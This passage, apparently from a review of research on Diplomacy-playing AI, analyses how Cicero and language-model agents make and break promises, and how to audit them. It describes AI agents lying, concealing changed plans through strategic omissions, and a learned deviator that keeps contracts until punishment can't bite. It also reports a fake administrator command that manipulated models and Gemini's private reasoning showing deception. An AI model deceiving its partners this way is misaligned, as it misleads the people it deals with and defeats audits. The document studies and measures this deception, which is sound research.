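The promise does have some influence on the new plan, because people who promise a support order usually give it. Suppose that after the message, the anchor gives the support a probability of 90% and the move to Venice 5%. At the anchor strength Cicero uses for its own moves, the support order gains an advantage of

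$$0.003 \times \ln\frac{0.90}{0.05} \approx 0.009$$

or about 0.9 percentage points of the final score. Cicero will break its promise for any larger gain. It doesn't count the cost of losing Austria's trust, since the value function can't read the messages.

Cicero also has no rule requiring it to tell Austria about the change. Any new message would reflect the new plan, but whether Cicero sends one depends on the model and rules that schedule its messages.

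Cicero's promises about later turns are even less connected to its plans, because it plans only the current turn. It fills in its intent for later turns with a model that predicts what people would intend, given the board and the two players' conversation. A message such as "I'll help you take Warsaw next year" therefore describes what a person might intend to do, not something Cicero has decided.

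### One filter for contradictions and one for costly messages

The dialogue model sometimes contradicts the plan it receives, so Cicero checks its messages before sending them. One filter uses a model that predicts orders from the board and the conversation. It estimates how likely Cicero's planned action is with and without the new message. If the message lowers that estimate by more than a set amount, Cicero discards the message.

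Bakhtin and colleagues tuned this filter on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played with people. Annotators found that 20 contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of them (65%), but it also dropped 24% of the other messages. This would reduce the share of contradictions from 2.0% to about 0.9%. The estimate is optimistic because the team set the threshold using the same 20 contradictions. With so few, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%. The filter checks only Cicero's own action on the current turn, so it isn't designed to catch a false claim about Germany's plans or an empty promise about next year.

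The other is the value filter from Cicero's planning system. This filter drops messages that would lower the agent's expected score. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who is about to play rock shouldn't say so. Suppose Cicero, as Italy, now plans to attack Vienna. As in the earlier example, the attack is worth 22% to Italy if Austria has left Vienna and 16% if it hasn't. The probabilities are invented.

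| Candidate message to Austria | Chance that Austria leaves Vienna | Italy's expected score | Fits the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm taking Vienna this turn." | 5% | 16.3% | Yes |
| "Germany looks weak. Good luck up there." | 60% | 19.6% | Doesn't mention it |
| "I'll support Vienna into Bohemia." | 85% | 21.1% | No |

The value filter would tend to drop the honest warning, and the contradiction filter should drop the false promise, but the friendly message passes both. That message contains nothing false about Italy's orders, yet Austria still leaves Vienna undefended. The design can therefore produce strategic omissions even if nobody programmed Cicero to deceive.

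The value filter doesn't check whether messages are true, so it won't stop a false promise that the contradiction filter misses. In this example it would even rate the lie highest. "Largely honest" fairly describes the team's aim if it means making few false statements about current plans, but it's misleading if it suggests that Cicero tells its allies what they would want to know.

### What the critics found in the games

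In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the published game records and argued that Cicero had lied, broken its agreements and planned deception in advance. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. This definition doesn't require an agent to have beliefs or intentions. They describe four main cases, two of them from game 438141.

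| Case | What Cicero did | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The North Sea | As France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England to help defend it | Apparently a lie |
| The empty border | As France, it agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, then proposed to Germany that they attack England | Changed plan, followed by an omission if it didn't tell England |
| The attack on Russia | As Austria, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to | Changed plan, unless it already intended the attack |
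| The phone call | After a ten-minute breakdown, it told a player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend | Invented excuse, unrelated to any planned move |

The North Sea case is the most serious. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain it, because Cicero had already agreed with Germany to betray England when it made England the promise. Cicero then told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack, and a person who did the same would be lying.

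It is less clear that Cicero planned to deceive England. The dialogue model receives all six of Cicero's conversations and learned from players who often told two neighbours different things. It could have imitated that pattern before Cicero's plan for the current turn included an attack. Checking this requires looking at the intent behind the message to England. If that intent already included the attack, the contradiction filter failed. Otherwise, the promise was about later turns that Cicero hadn't planned yet.

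When Russia asked why Cicero had attacked it, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take its gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. Cicero's intents contain planned orders but no reasons, so the dialogue model had to come up with a plausible explanation. That explanation might still be correct, and an investigator could check whether Cicero's planning had predicted a Russian attack.

The excuse about the phone call looks like the other invented personal details the team tried to block. Park and colleagues suggest the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem more like a person. That is possible, but nothing in Cicero's planning represents a girlfriend or a phone, and the dialogue model would probably have written something similar even if the excuse had no effect on the game.

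Park and colleagues also say the team trained Cicero on a truthful subset of the records, but only the intent model was trained that way. The dialogue model learned from the players' lies as well.

According to Park and colleagues, the Cicero developer Mike Lewis claimed that the agent would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. These cases refute that claim. Cicero's planner can choose to attack an ally whenever the expected gain is large enough. But a few examples from 40 games don't show how often Cicero deceived people. Park and colleagues give no rate, and the Cicero paper doesn't report how many promises the agent kept in the league.

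### Counting broken commitments

In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure whether Cicero kept its word, using 24 games in which people labelled their own lies. People filled 69 seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Each game had up to 14 turns, and the researchers paid participants at least $70 per game. The human players knew they were facing programs. They entered their planned orders before each negotiation began, so the researchers could see whether their plans changed.

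To compare messages with orders, the team trained a parser to turn sentences into abstract meaning representations, diagrams of who does what to whom. "I'll support you into Sweden" becomes a support action with a supporter, a recipient and a destination. On a 100-point measure of agreement with human annotations, a general parser scored 22.8. Training on Diplomacy messages and adding details such as the sender's country raised the score to 66.6.

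A commitment counts as broken when the promised order isn't among those the player submits. To measure persuasion, the researchers also look at what the other player had planned. If $a$ is an action that player $i$ suggests to $j$, then $i$ has persuaded $j$ when

$$a \in A_j^{\text{final}} \quad\text{and}\quad a \notin A_j^{\text{intent}}$$

where $A_j^{\text{final}}$ is the set of orders $j$ submits and $A_j^{\text{intent}}$ is what $j$ planned before the negotiation.

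| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. Yet players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

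The conclusion about deception depends on counting broken commitments per message. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107. Counted per seat, Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per game and people broke about 1.4. An agent can lower its rate per message by adding small talk. The fairest comparison would divide by the number of promises each side made, which the study doesn't report.

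The detector also makes many mistakes. In a sample of 4,792 messages, experts identified 28 cases of deception. The detector found 20 of these and raised 19 false alarms, for a precision of 51% and a recall of 71%. The false alarms came to 0.4% of all messages, nearly as much as the gap between the measured rates at which Cicero deceived people and people deceived Cicero. If people and Cicero wrote equally clearly, the errors would affect both rates about equally. But the parser sometimes wrongly reads moves into short replies such as "Sure", so if people wrote more of these than Cicero did, they would look less reliable than they were.

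In one false alarm, Italy agreed to retreat if it was driven out of Serbia, but the parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia. The detector also misses false offers of alliance, because it looks only for specific moves, and it checks no further back than the previous message. It can't distinguish a lie from a changed plan. In one game, France agreed to keep Burgundy empty, marked the message as true, and then moved there.

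The persuasion results are more reliable, with a precision of 81% and a recall of 72%. Cicero and people each made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, but people accepted another person's suggestion about twice as often as Cicero's. Cicero may have made worse arguments, and people may also have rejected its advice because they thought it came from a program.

Players guessed throughout each game which opponents were programs. Their average F-score reached 0.81 by the end, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as evidence that people can reliably identify Cicero. But roughly two thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero. If the score measures how well people detected Cicero, someone who called every opponent a program would have scored about 0.8.

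### Does Cicero win without cooperation?

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it had 99 of the 168 seats, so one of its copies would have finished first in about 14 games even if it had played no better than the people. The supply centre counts show its strength more clearly. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres as Austria and 6.9 as Turkey, while people averaged 1.0 and 1.1 with these powers. As Italy, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9.

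Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much of Cicero's strength came from communication by running 180 games between copies of the agent. In each game, three copies could exchange messages and four could not. The three could use ordinary English in 60 games, only messages about moves in another 60, and random messages from old games in the other 60.

Being able to discuss moves added an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with exchanging random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Neither form of real communication differed significantly from random messages. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The researchers conclude that Cicero wins mostly through tactics, not cooperation.

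This conclusion is plausible, but the restricted games are weak evidence for it because no people took part. Only three copies of Cicero could talk, so messages could pass between just three of the 21 pairs of players. Meta's simulations also suggested that Cicero may be particularly hard to influence by talking. In the human league, negotiation did improve the coordination of Cicero's orders, so its messages had some use. A better test would put restricted and unrestricted versions of Cicero in games with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten games with a restricted version, enough to notice a collapse in Cicero's play but not a modest decline.

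### Making broken promises expensive

Cicero's designers tried to make it honest by tying its messages to its plans. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, looked for conditions in which an agent does better by keeping its promises. Their DeepMind agents learned no-press play from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. They never saw human messages, and they negotiated through contracts rather than in English. Each contract limited what both sides could do on the next turn.

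The researchers tried two kinds of contract. A peace contract forbids two players from attacking each other, and the two sign it if both propose it. The other kind specifies every order that both sides will give. To find good contracts, the agents simulate the next turn under various agreements and look for one that benefits both sides compared with having no deal. Their method is based on the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the agreement with the highest value of

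$$(u_i - d_i)(u_j - d_j)$$

where $u$ is a player's expected result under the contract and $d$ is its expected result without one. A deal that gives one side 5 points and the other 1 has a product of 5, while a deal that gives each side 3 has a product of 9, so the method prefers the balanced deal.

When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not. Other agents, called "deviators", signed contracts but were free to break them. The more sophisticated deviators assumed their partner would keep the contract and looked for the most profitable response. Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

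Two kinds of defence reduced this advantage. One agent stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with it. The other, called a sanctioning agent, spent the rest of the game trying to harm the offender. It chose actions to maximise

$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where $V_i$ is its own chance of winning, $V_j$ is the offender's, and $\alpha$ is the weight it gives to punishment, which the researchers set to 1. Suppose one action gives the agent a 20% chance and the offender 25%, while another gives them 18% and 15%. An ordinary agent picks the first. The sanctioning agent picks the second, giving up two points to cost the offender ten. When most players were sanctioning agents, constant deviators won less often than they did.

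Kramár and colleagues then let a deviator learn when to break a contract. It kept every contract until the immediate gain was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They optimised these two thresholds in games against six sanctioning agents. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of the contracts that specified orders. With peace contracts, it typically broke its first agreement around turn 82, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won just over half the games in which it broke an agreement.

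The deviator learned to keep its promises only until punishment no longer mattered, much as some human players save a betrayal for late in the game. It won slightly more often than the sanctioning agents, by 1.7% with peace contracts and 1.0% with the other kind. But an auditor who saw only the 99.8% figure would miss the broken promises that decided games.

The method would be hard to transfer directly to Cicero. The sanctioning agents can see exactly what a contract requires and whether someone has broken it. Cicero negotiates in English, so a player who breaks a promise can claim that it was conditional or that they typed the wrong order. An agent that punished every mismatch would attack allies who had made honest mistakes. Punishing also hurts the agent that does it, so agents that keep learning might stop punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that their population of sanctioning agents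 was only close to stable. They suggest repeated games against the same opponents as one way to strengthen the incentive to cooperate, but Cicero played anonymously, so it couldn't have carried a reputation from one league game to the next.

### An audit from the logs

The following procedure for auditing an agent like Cicero uses the plans behind each message as well as the messages and final orders, which are not enough on their own.

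1. Log every message with its time, its recipient and the intent that produced it. Save each new plan and the messages that the filters rejected, along with the reason for each rejection.
2. Mark the promises. Record the unit, the promised order, the turn and any conditions, and include agreements not to attack or to keep a region empty. If a parser does this, have people check everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes.
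3. Remove promises whose conditions weren't met or that became impossible, for example because another player had destroyed the unit.
4. Compare each remaining promise with the intent at the time of sending and with the final order, then classify it with the table below.

| Intent when sent | Final order | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the promise | Fits the promise | Kept |
| Fits the promise | Breaks it, and the agent warned the recipient | Changed plan, disclosed |
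| Fits the promise | Breaks it, and the agent gave no warning | Changed plan, concealed |
| Contradicts the promise | Breaks it | False promise, the nearest equivalent of a lie |
| Contradicts the promise | Fits the promise | False when sent, but kept after replanning |

5. Put promises about later turns in a separate group if the agent doesn't plan that far ahead. An intent that came from an imitation model isn't evidence that the agent meant to keep its word.
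6. For each changed plan, find the first new plan that dropped the promised order and the message that came just before it. Check how much time was left to warn the recipient.
7. Look for omissions on turns when the agent attacked someone it had been cooperating with. Read what it wrote to the victim after the attack entered its plan, and whether the value filter rejected a message that would have revealed it.
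8. Estimate how much each broken promise cost the recipient. The value function can do this, as in the 2025 lie-detection work by Wongkamjan and colleagues. In the Vienna example, Austria expects 20% if Italy keeps its promise, 15% if the support simply fails to arrive, and 9% if Italy attacks, so the attack costs Austria more than twice as much as the missing support.
9. Calculate the share of promises broken, not the share of messages, and compare it with the share for people in similar positions. Since people's plans aren't in the logs, ask them to enter their intended orders before and during negotiation. To distinguish reliably between rates of 2% and 4%, an audit needs roughly 1,100 promises from each side, and more if many come from the same few games.

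## Deciding how much human play a large language model needs

Cicero's language model had to learn from the archive how people talk about Diplomacy. Newer general models can already discuss the game, so developers can now choose how much human play to add. The simplest option is to give an existing model the rules and the position in a prompt, with no further training. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model on games, or build a specialised system like Cicero with its own imitation policies, value function and planner.

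### Prompting a model with no Diplomacy training

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, describe a program that lets an ordinary language model play full press games. Each turn, the program writes out every power's units and supply centres, the recent orders, and the model's own notes, goals and opinion of each other player. For each of the model's units, it adds the neighbouring regions, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres to capture, so that the model doesn't have to work these out from a map. (The published sample wrongly lists Tyrolia as a supply centre, so an agent that trusted it might waste a turn going there.)

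The models exchange messages, summarise what they have agreed and then write their orders. If a model answers too slowly or gives an invalid order, the program prompts it again and eventually makes the unit hold.

To compare models, the researchers had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The games ended in 1925 at the latest. France's score was

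$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + C + W\,(Y_{\text{max}} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

where $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year France was eliminated or, if it survived, the final year. $C$ is its number of centres at that point, and $W$ is 1 for an outright win and 0 otherwise. Counting years from 1900, a France that survives with ten centres scores 25 + 10 = 35, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

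Of the 12 models in the published list, OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, and the small Gemma 3 had the lowest, 29.4. Survival alone is worth 25 points, so if Gemma 3 survived every game, it finished with about four centres on average, one more than France starts with. Larger models generally did better, but the margins of error for the top six overlap. Twenty games cost between $15 and $250, depending on the model.

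The models still made many basic mistakes. The game rejected 6% to 14% of their orders, and smaller models often ordered most of their units to hold. Rewriting the instructions to discourage holding, with lines such as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", cut Mistral-Small's share of hold orders from 58.9% to 24.1% and raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games out of ten to nine.

A general model's style depends so much on the prompt that it is hard to say how aggressive or humanlike the model is. Even the standard prompt included an instruction to expand aggressively.

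### What models do with each other's promises

Duffy and colleagues also checked whether four models kept their promises, using eight games for each model. GPT-4o identified the promises France made and judged whether France's next orders kept them. The table gives the share it judged broken.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
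| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Models may break some promises because those promises are harder to keep. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write exactly the right order. The standard prompt listed the legal supports for the model's own units but not for other players' units, so the model had to work those out. Many of these "betrayals" may therefore be unintentional.

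The judge may also have made mistakes. On a sample of 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time, but all three were GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so this shows only that GPT-4o was fairly consistent. After the negotiations, the program prompts each model to write down whether it means to keep its agreements. Researchers could compare these notes with the promises and orders to separate the models' lies from their mistakes, much as in an audit of Cicero's logs.

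Another experiment tested whether a model playing Turkey could improve the other powers' opinion of Turkey. Mistral-Small played those powers, all of which began as Turkey's enemies. Lies worked 11% of the time, while a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked 31% of the time. Such a command would hardly work on a person, so an agent that learned to negotiate against models like this could learn tricks that are useless or harmful with people.

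Duffy and colleagues also suspected that o3's good relationships held it back, because it was reluctant to attack its friends. Without messages, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), but with messages the gap was only 0.65 (p = 0.79). The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the two gaps differ by about 2.5 points, and the standard error of that difference, estimated from the p-values, is nearly 3.

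All the opponents in these experiments were models. BRBot had already done well by exploiting a particular program, so a high score against Devstral-Small is weak evidence of how the same agent would do with people.

### Fine-tuning on moves

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned Llama 3, a general model with 8 billion parameters, to play no-press Diplomacy. Their agent chooses an order for one unit at a time. For a player with $D$ units in position $s$, the probability of a full action is

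$$\pi(a^1,\ldots,a^D \mid s) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \pi(a^d \mid s, a^1,\ldots,a^{d-1})$$

where $a^d$ is the order to unit $d$. With 26 possible orders per unit, five units have almost 12 million combinations, but the model only has to choose from 26 orders five times.

In the paper's sample prompt, Turkey has already ordered an army in Bulgaria and a fleet in the Aegean Sea to support its Ionian fleet into Greece, and the model must now choose the Ionian fleet's order. It can see the two support orders, so it has good reason to choose Greece. Choosing the support orders is harder, because they are only worthwhile if the Ionian fleet is likely to make that move. Xu and colleagues therefore define the value of each unit's order to account for all the orders that could follow.

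The paper proves that choosing orders this way can give exactly the same probabilities as piKL applied to the whole action. Calculating those values takes too much computation in practice, so the paper replaces the sum over all the later orders with the value of one complete action. The proof doesn't guarantee how closely the trained agent matches piKL's probabilities.

Splitting up the action made a large difference in games against six copies of DipNet, the imitation agent.

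| How the model chooses orders | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All units at once | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| One unit at a time | 9.9% | 29.4% |

According to Xu and colleagues, DipLLM needed only 1.5% of the data Cicero used. They estimated Cicero's total from its GPU use because Meta hadn't published it. Cicero used up to 448 GPUs to generate training data from games played by agents. Most of the reduction seems to be in these games, so the figure doesn't mean that DipLLM needs only 1.5% as many human games.

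DipLLM learned from games played by DipNet, and piKL calculated the action values with DipNet as the anchor. DipNet had learned from human games, so DipLLM depends on human play even though it didn't train directly on human records. Once someone has trained a good imitation agent, others can use its games without access to the original archive, but agents trained on those games will also inherit its mistakes about how people play.

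In a mixed pool of agents, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero, playing without its planning system, scored 20.8%. None of the games had messages. DipLLM also played against six copies of Cicero with planning. Xu and colleagues say it won more than 14.3% of these games even when Cicero planned more deeply, but a table in their appendix gives a win rate of 13.1% and an average score of 16.7% against Cicero. DipLLM therefore looks at least competitive with Cicero at choosing moves, and it takes only 10% to 20% as long per turn.

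DipLLM was much stronger than general models from 2024 and early 2025. In another pool, it scored 60.7%, compared with 16.3% for o3-mini, 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% for GPT-4o. The gap may be smaller with today's models. Xu and colleagues didn't test DipLLM with people or report how well it predicts human orders.

### Training a model on its score

A model can also learn from its results instead of from good moves. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that had learned press Diplomacy this way, at a cost of about $30,000. The model received a reward of 1 for each centre it gained, a bonus for having more centres than it started with, and 0.02 for each message it sent during a movement turn. The training had no KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

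The model improved in only one of the two training runs the researchers looked at. The behaviours that changed during that run included dividing the map into "your area" and "my area", switching languages mid-conversation, and speaking as Napoleon.

The reward did not depend on whether people would understand or trust the agent. A model that starts with good English may stop writing like a Diplomacy player if its training rewards only supply centres and messages, just as DNVI drifted away from human play.

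### Learning to talk like a Diplomacy player

Li and colleagues fine-tuned general models to write more like people. They adapted their eight tactics from *It Takes Two to Negotiate* and grouped them by Aristotle's three means of persuasion.

| Kind of appeal | Tactic | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Discussing moves | Plans or goals for the sender's or recipient's moves |
| Credibility (ethos) | Sharing information | What another player has done or may do |
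| Logic (logos) | Reasoning | Reasons for a past or future move |
| Emotion (pathos) | Building rapport | Building trust and mutual understanding |
| Emotion (pathos) | Apologising | Regret about past moves |
| Emotion (pathos) | Complimenting | Praise for the recipient or their moves |
| Emotion (pathos) | Reassuring | Support for the recipient's position in the game |
| Emotion (pathos) | Personal thoughts | The sender's opinions or feelings |

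To see whether a language model could recognise the tactics, three of the authors labelled 128 messages. Their average agreement with one another was 0.678 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Models given only a short question agreed poorly with the authors, but instructions and examples helped considerably. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 did best, and agreed with the authors more closely than paid crowd workers did.

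High agreement on a rare tactic can be misleading, however. For two judges answering yes or no,

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{P_a - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = 2q(1-q)$$

where $P_a$ is how often they agree and $q$ is their average share of "yes" answers. Suppose 5% of messages contain an apology and the model never finds one. It still agrees with the experts 95% of the time. Here $q$ is 2.5%, so $P_e$ is about 0.049 and AC1 is about 0.95, although the model is useless for finding apologies. The high agreement that Li and colleagues found for apologies and compliments may partly reflect how rare these are. Precision and recall for each tactic would be more informative.

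Qwen3 then labeled 4,000 human games. The administrator of webDiplomacy had chosen games with several experienced and reliable players, so the players in this sample were probably better than the site's average.

Not all of the tactics' positive correlations with gaining centres held once the researchers controlled for message length and the other tactics. Discussing moves (0.54) and building rapport (0.41) still had clearly positive coefficients, but those for reasoning (−0.18), sharing information (−0.15) and reassurance (−0.25) became negative. Li and colleagues conclude that appeals to logic and credibility work best. That doesn't fit these results, because reasoning, the only logical tactic, has a negative coefficient, while building rapport, which has a positive one, is an emotional tactic.

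They also compared each eventual winner with a randomly chosen loser from the same game when both had the same number of centres. At five centres, winners used about 20 tactics per year and losers 12.5. At six, the figures were 17.9 and 11.2. This is better evidence than the simple correlations because it rules out the possibility that winners talked more only because they were already larger. It doesn't rule out greater skill as an explanation.

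The untuned models wrote more stiffly than people. They tended to send formal assurances such as "Let us continue to work together", while people teased each other, hedged, and wrote things like "as long as they die, I'm content". Magistral, the largest of the three models, came closest to people's mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it, particularly in how it discussed moves and shared information.

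Fine-tuning narrowed these gaps only slightly. Li and colleagues found that cosine distance, which compares the mix of tactics and ignores the total amount, improved by 2.2% for the reasoning model and 0.7% for Magistral. They also checked vocabulary, and found that people used words related to credibility and social ties at a rate of 0.317. After fine-tuning, the reasoning model's rate rose from 0.630 to 0.642 and Magistral's from 0.505 to 0.513, which moved both further from the human rate. Only the ordinary Llama model moved closer, from 0.455 to 0.438.

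Messages with a humanlike mix of tactics can also contain nonsense. In one sample, the fine-tuned reasoning model agrees to a plan and offers to "move my army from Belgium to Moscow", which no army can do in one turn. Li and colleagues present this model's messages as examples of clearer planning after fine-tuning. The message discusses moves and sounds cooperative, but a human ally would immediately see that the sender doesn't understand the map. Builders who fine-tune on dialogue still need something like Cicero's filters to check messages against the board.

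### Current models with human opponents

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study in which people play Diplomacy against current general models. The closest study, *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler game based on *Risk*. In it, 40 students and faculty members played a total of 82 games, each against three language models. The four players negotiate privately, can break any agreement, and each try to capture two secret regions. The researchers made the map easy to reason about so that negotiation would matter more than it does in Diplomacy.

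People won 41.5% of their games. A mixture of six models won 22.0% from the same starting positions, and the strongest of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6%. This suggests that a good general model can roughly match these people without any records of humans playing the game. But the people were also new to the game, whereas experienced Diplomacy players share openings and expectations that a model may not know.

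The models also negotiated differently from people:

| | People | Mixed models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Offers accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of support per deal | 0.063 | 0.382 | 0.519 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

According to the abstract, people were significantly less reliable than the models, but the difference is significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro (p = 0.00062), not for the mixed models (p = 0.43). Gemini kept more of its agreements than people did, but its private reasoning showed deception in 31.2% of negotiations.

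Gemini won games despite being less humanlike, and people might even prefer a partner that promises more help and keeps its word more often. O'Neill and colleagues measured agreements and wins, but not whether players would choose Gemini as an ally again. Prompting can also change these habits. In a larger set of games, telling the mixed models to bargain harder raised their win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%.

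### When human records are worth the trouble

The reported costs cover different things, so they only give a rough idea of the effort each choice involves.

| Choice | Human Diplomacy games | Reported cost or computing | Opponents in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None added | $0.75 to $12.50 per game | Models |
| Fine-tuning on moves (DipLLM) | Indirectly, through DipNet | An 8-billion-parameter model, with tests on up to 500 generated games | Programs, no-press |
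| Training on the score (Qwen3) | None added | About $30,000 | Other agents |
| Specialised system (Cicero) | 125,261 | Up to 448 GPUs for self-play | People and programs |

Developers have little reason to seek access to a private archive if their agent only has to negotiate in readable English and finish a game. General models learn English without any Diplomacy-specific training. Their training data probably also includes rulebooks, strategy articles and some recorded games, so a model may still have learned something about how people play even if no game records are added.

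Someone who mainly wants strong no-press moves can start with DipLLM's method and an existing imitation agent. An agent that has to cooperate with people also needs to follow their conventions, as DORA's failure showed. Nobody seems to have tested whether general language models have learned these conventions from their training text.

Researchers could first test how well a general model predicts the orders in recorded no-press games. They would need games played after the model's training data ended, since it may have memorised older ones. If it predicted human orders about as well as an imitation policy does, it might need no further human games to plan sensibly in games with people. The test would probably require only a few hundred games, far fewer than training an imitation policy from scratch.

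Agents meant to play or write like people need human records most. Designers can't derive humanlike behaviour from the rules or the score, and prompting a model to sound casual won't teach it when people apologise, how often they take risks or which mistakes they make. Specialised training doesn't guarantee humanlike play either. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert player recalls that Diplodocus often made moves that experienced people avoid. As Germany, usually an army power, it built mainly fleets early in the game, and it often abandoned regions that people would consider vital to defend.

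## Judging what the records can show about human preferences

A model can predict what Diplomacy players will do without showing what they want. To infer people's preferences from the records, researchers have to add assumptions, and each one makes the conclusion less certain.

Suppose everyone knows that a game will end after fall 1908. France has 9 centres, Germany has 8, and the other three surviving powers have 7, 6 and 4. France and Germany have been allies since 1903. On the last turn, France promises to stay out of Munich and then takes it from Germany. Under sum-of-squares scoring, this raises France's score from 32.9% to 40.0% and lowers Germany's from 26.0% to 19.6%.

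| Question | Added assumption | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What do players do in this game? | New games have the same rules and similar players | Players in France's position often attack on the last turn |
| Which partners do they accept? | They had alternatives and knew what the partner was like | Germany was happy to work with France |
| What do they value? | A theory of how people get from what they want to what they do | France cares more about seven points than about keeping its word |
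| How would they act outside the game? | Their values and norms stay the same in other settings | France's player would cheat a business partner on the last day of a contract |

Only the prediction about new games is easy to check, by testing the model on games it hasn't seen. The log alone isn't enough to support the conclusion about partners. Germany supported France for five years, but perhaps only because its other neighbours were worse partners. A better test would be whether Germany's player works with France's player again in a later game. Researchers could check this in the WebDiplomacy corpus, which links games by account, but only for games where players can see whom they are playing.

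### One betrayal, four motives

The order to take Munich is consistent with four different explanations of France's attack. France may have wanted the points. It may have believed, wrongly, that Germany was about to attack first. It may still have resented losing Belgium to Germany in 1905, and would have attacked even for no points. Or it may think that a last-turn attack is a normal part of Diplomacy, and expect Germany to think so too.

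| Explanation | Change that should prevent the attack |
|---|---|
| France wanted a higher score | Give all survivors equal shares, so that Munich is worth nothing |
| France feared a German attack | Show France that Germany has ordered its units to hold |
| France held a grudge | Replace Germany with an ally that never harmed France |
| France thought the attack was normal | Play among people who have agreed that last-turn attacks are bad form |

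These tests could tell the motives apart if people generally act in ways that get them what they want. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the records.

### Why more records don't settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that some such assumption is always necessary. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy,

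$$\pi = p(R)$$

and tries to work out $p$ and $R$ from it. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is very short: choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Knowing what France would do in every possible position wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

Preferring simple explanations of a player's moves does not rule out silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that several silly explanations are about as short as any can be. For example, France might want nothing and attack out of pure habit, or it might want only to do exactly what it does. Reversing both the goal and the planning in a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. France would then want to lose but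 plan so badly that it keeps doing well.

The argument that sensible explanations are longer than the silly ones is weaker, and is presented as a conjecture. Human motives are complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that produces the behaviour might contain the motives. The reversed explanation is a problem either way, because it is about as short as the sensible one.

Researchers studying Diplomacy can safely ignore the possibility that the player controlling France wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs that let us dismiss such explanations "normative assumptions", and argue that people must share some of them because people often agree about each other's motives. The greater difficulty in practice is that these assumptions don't rule out any of the four ordinary explanations of the attack on Munich.

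The same problem affects numbers, as piKL's mix of habit and expected gain shows. Suppose players in France's position attack 60% of the time, and that λ is 0.03. The attack rate then fits any of these combinations:

| Attack rate from habit alone | Value of attacking to the player |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.4 points better than keeping the promise |
| 60% | No better or worse |
| 90% | 5.4 points worse |

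The same 60% could come from players who like betrayal, don't care about it, or dislike it but do it because everyone else does. Cicero's designers didn't have to choose between these explanations, because they had defined value in advance as the final score.

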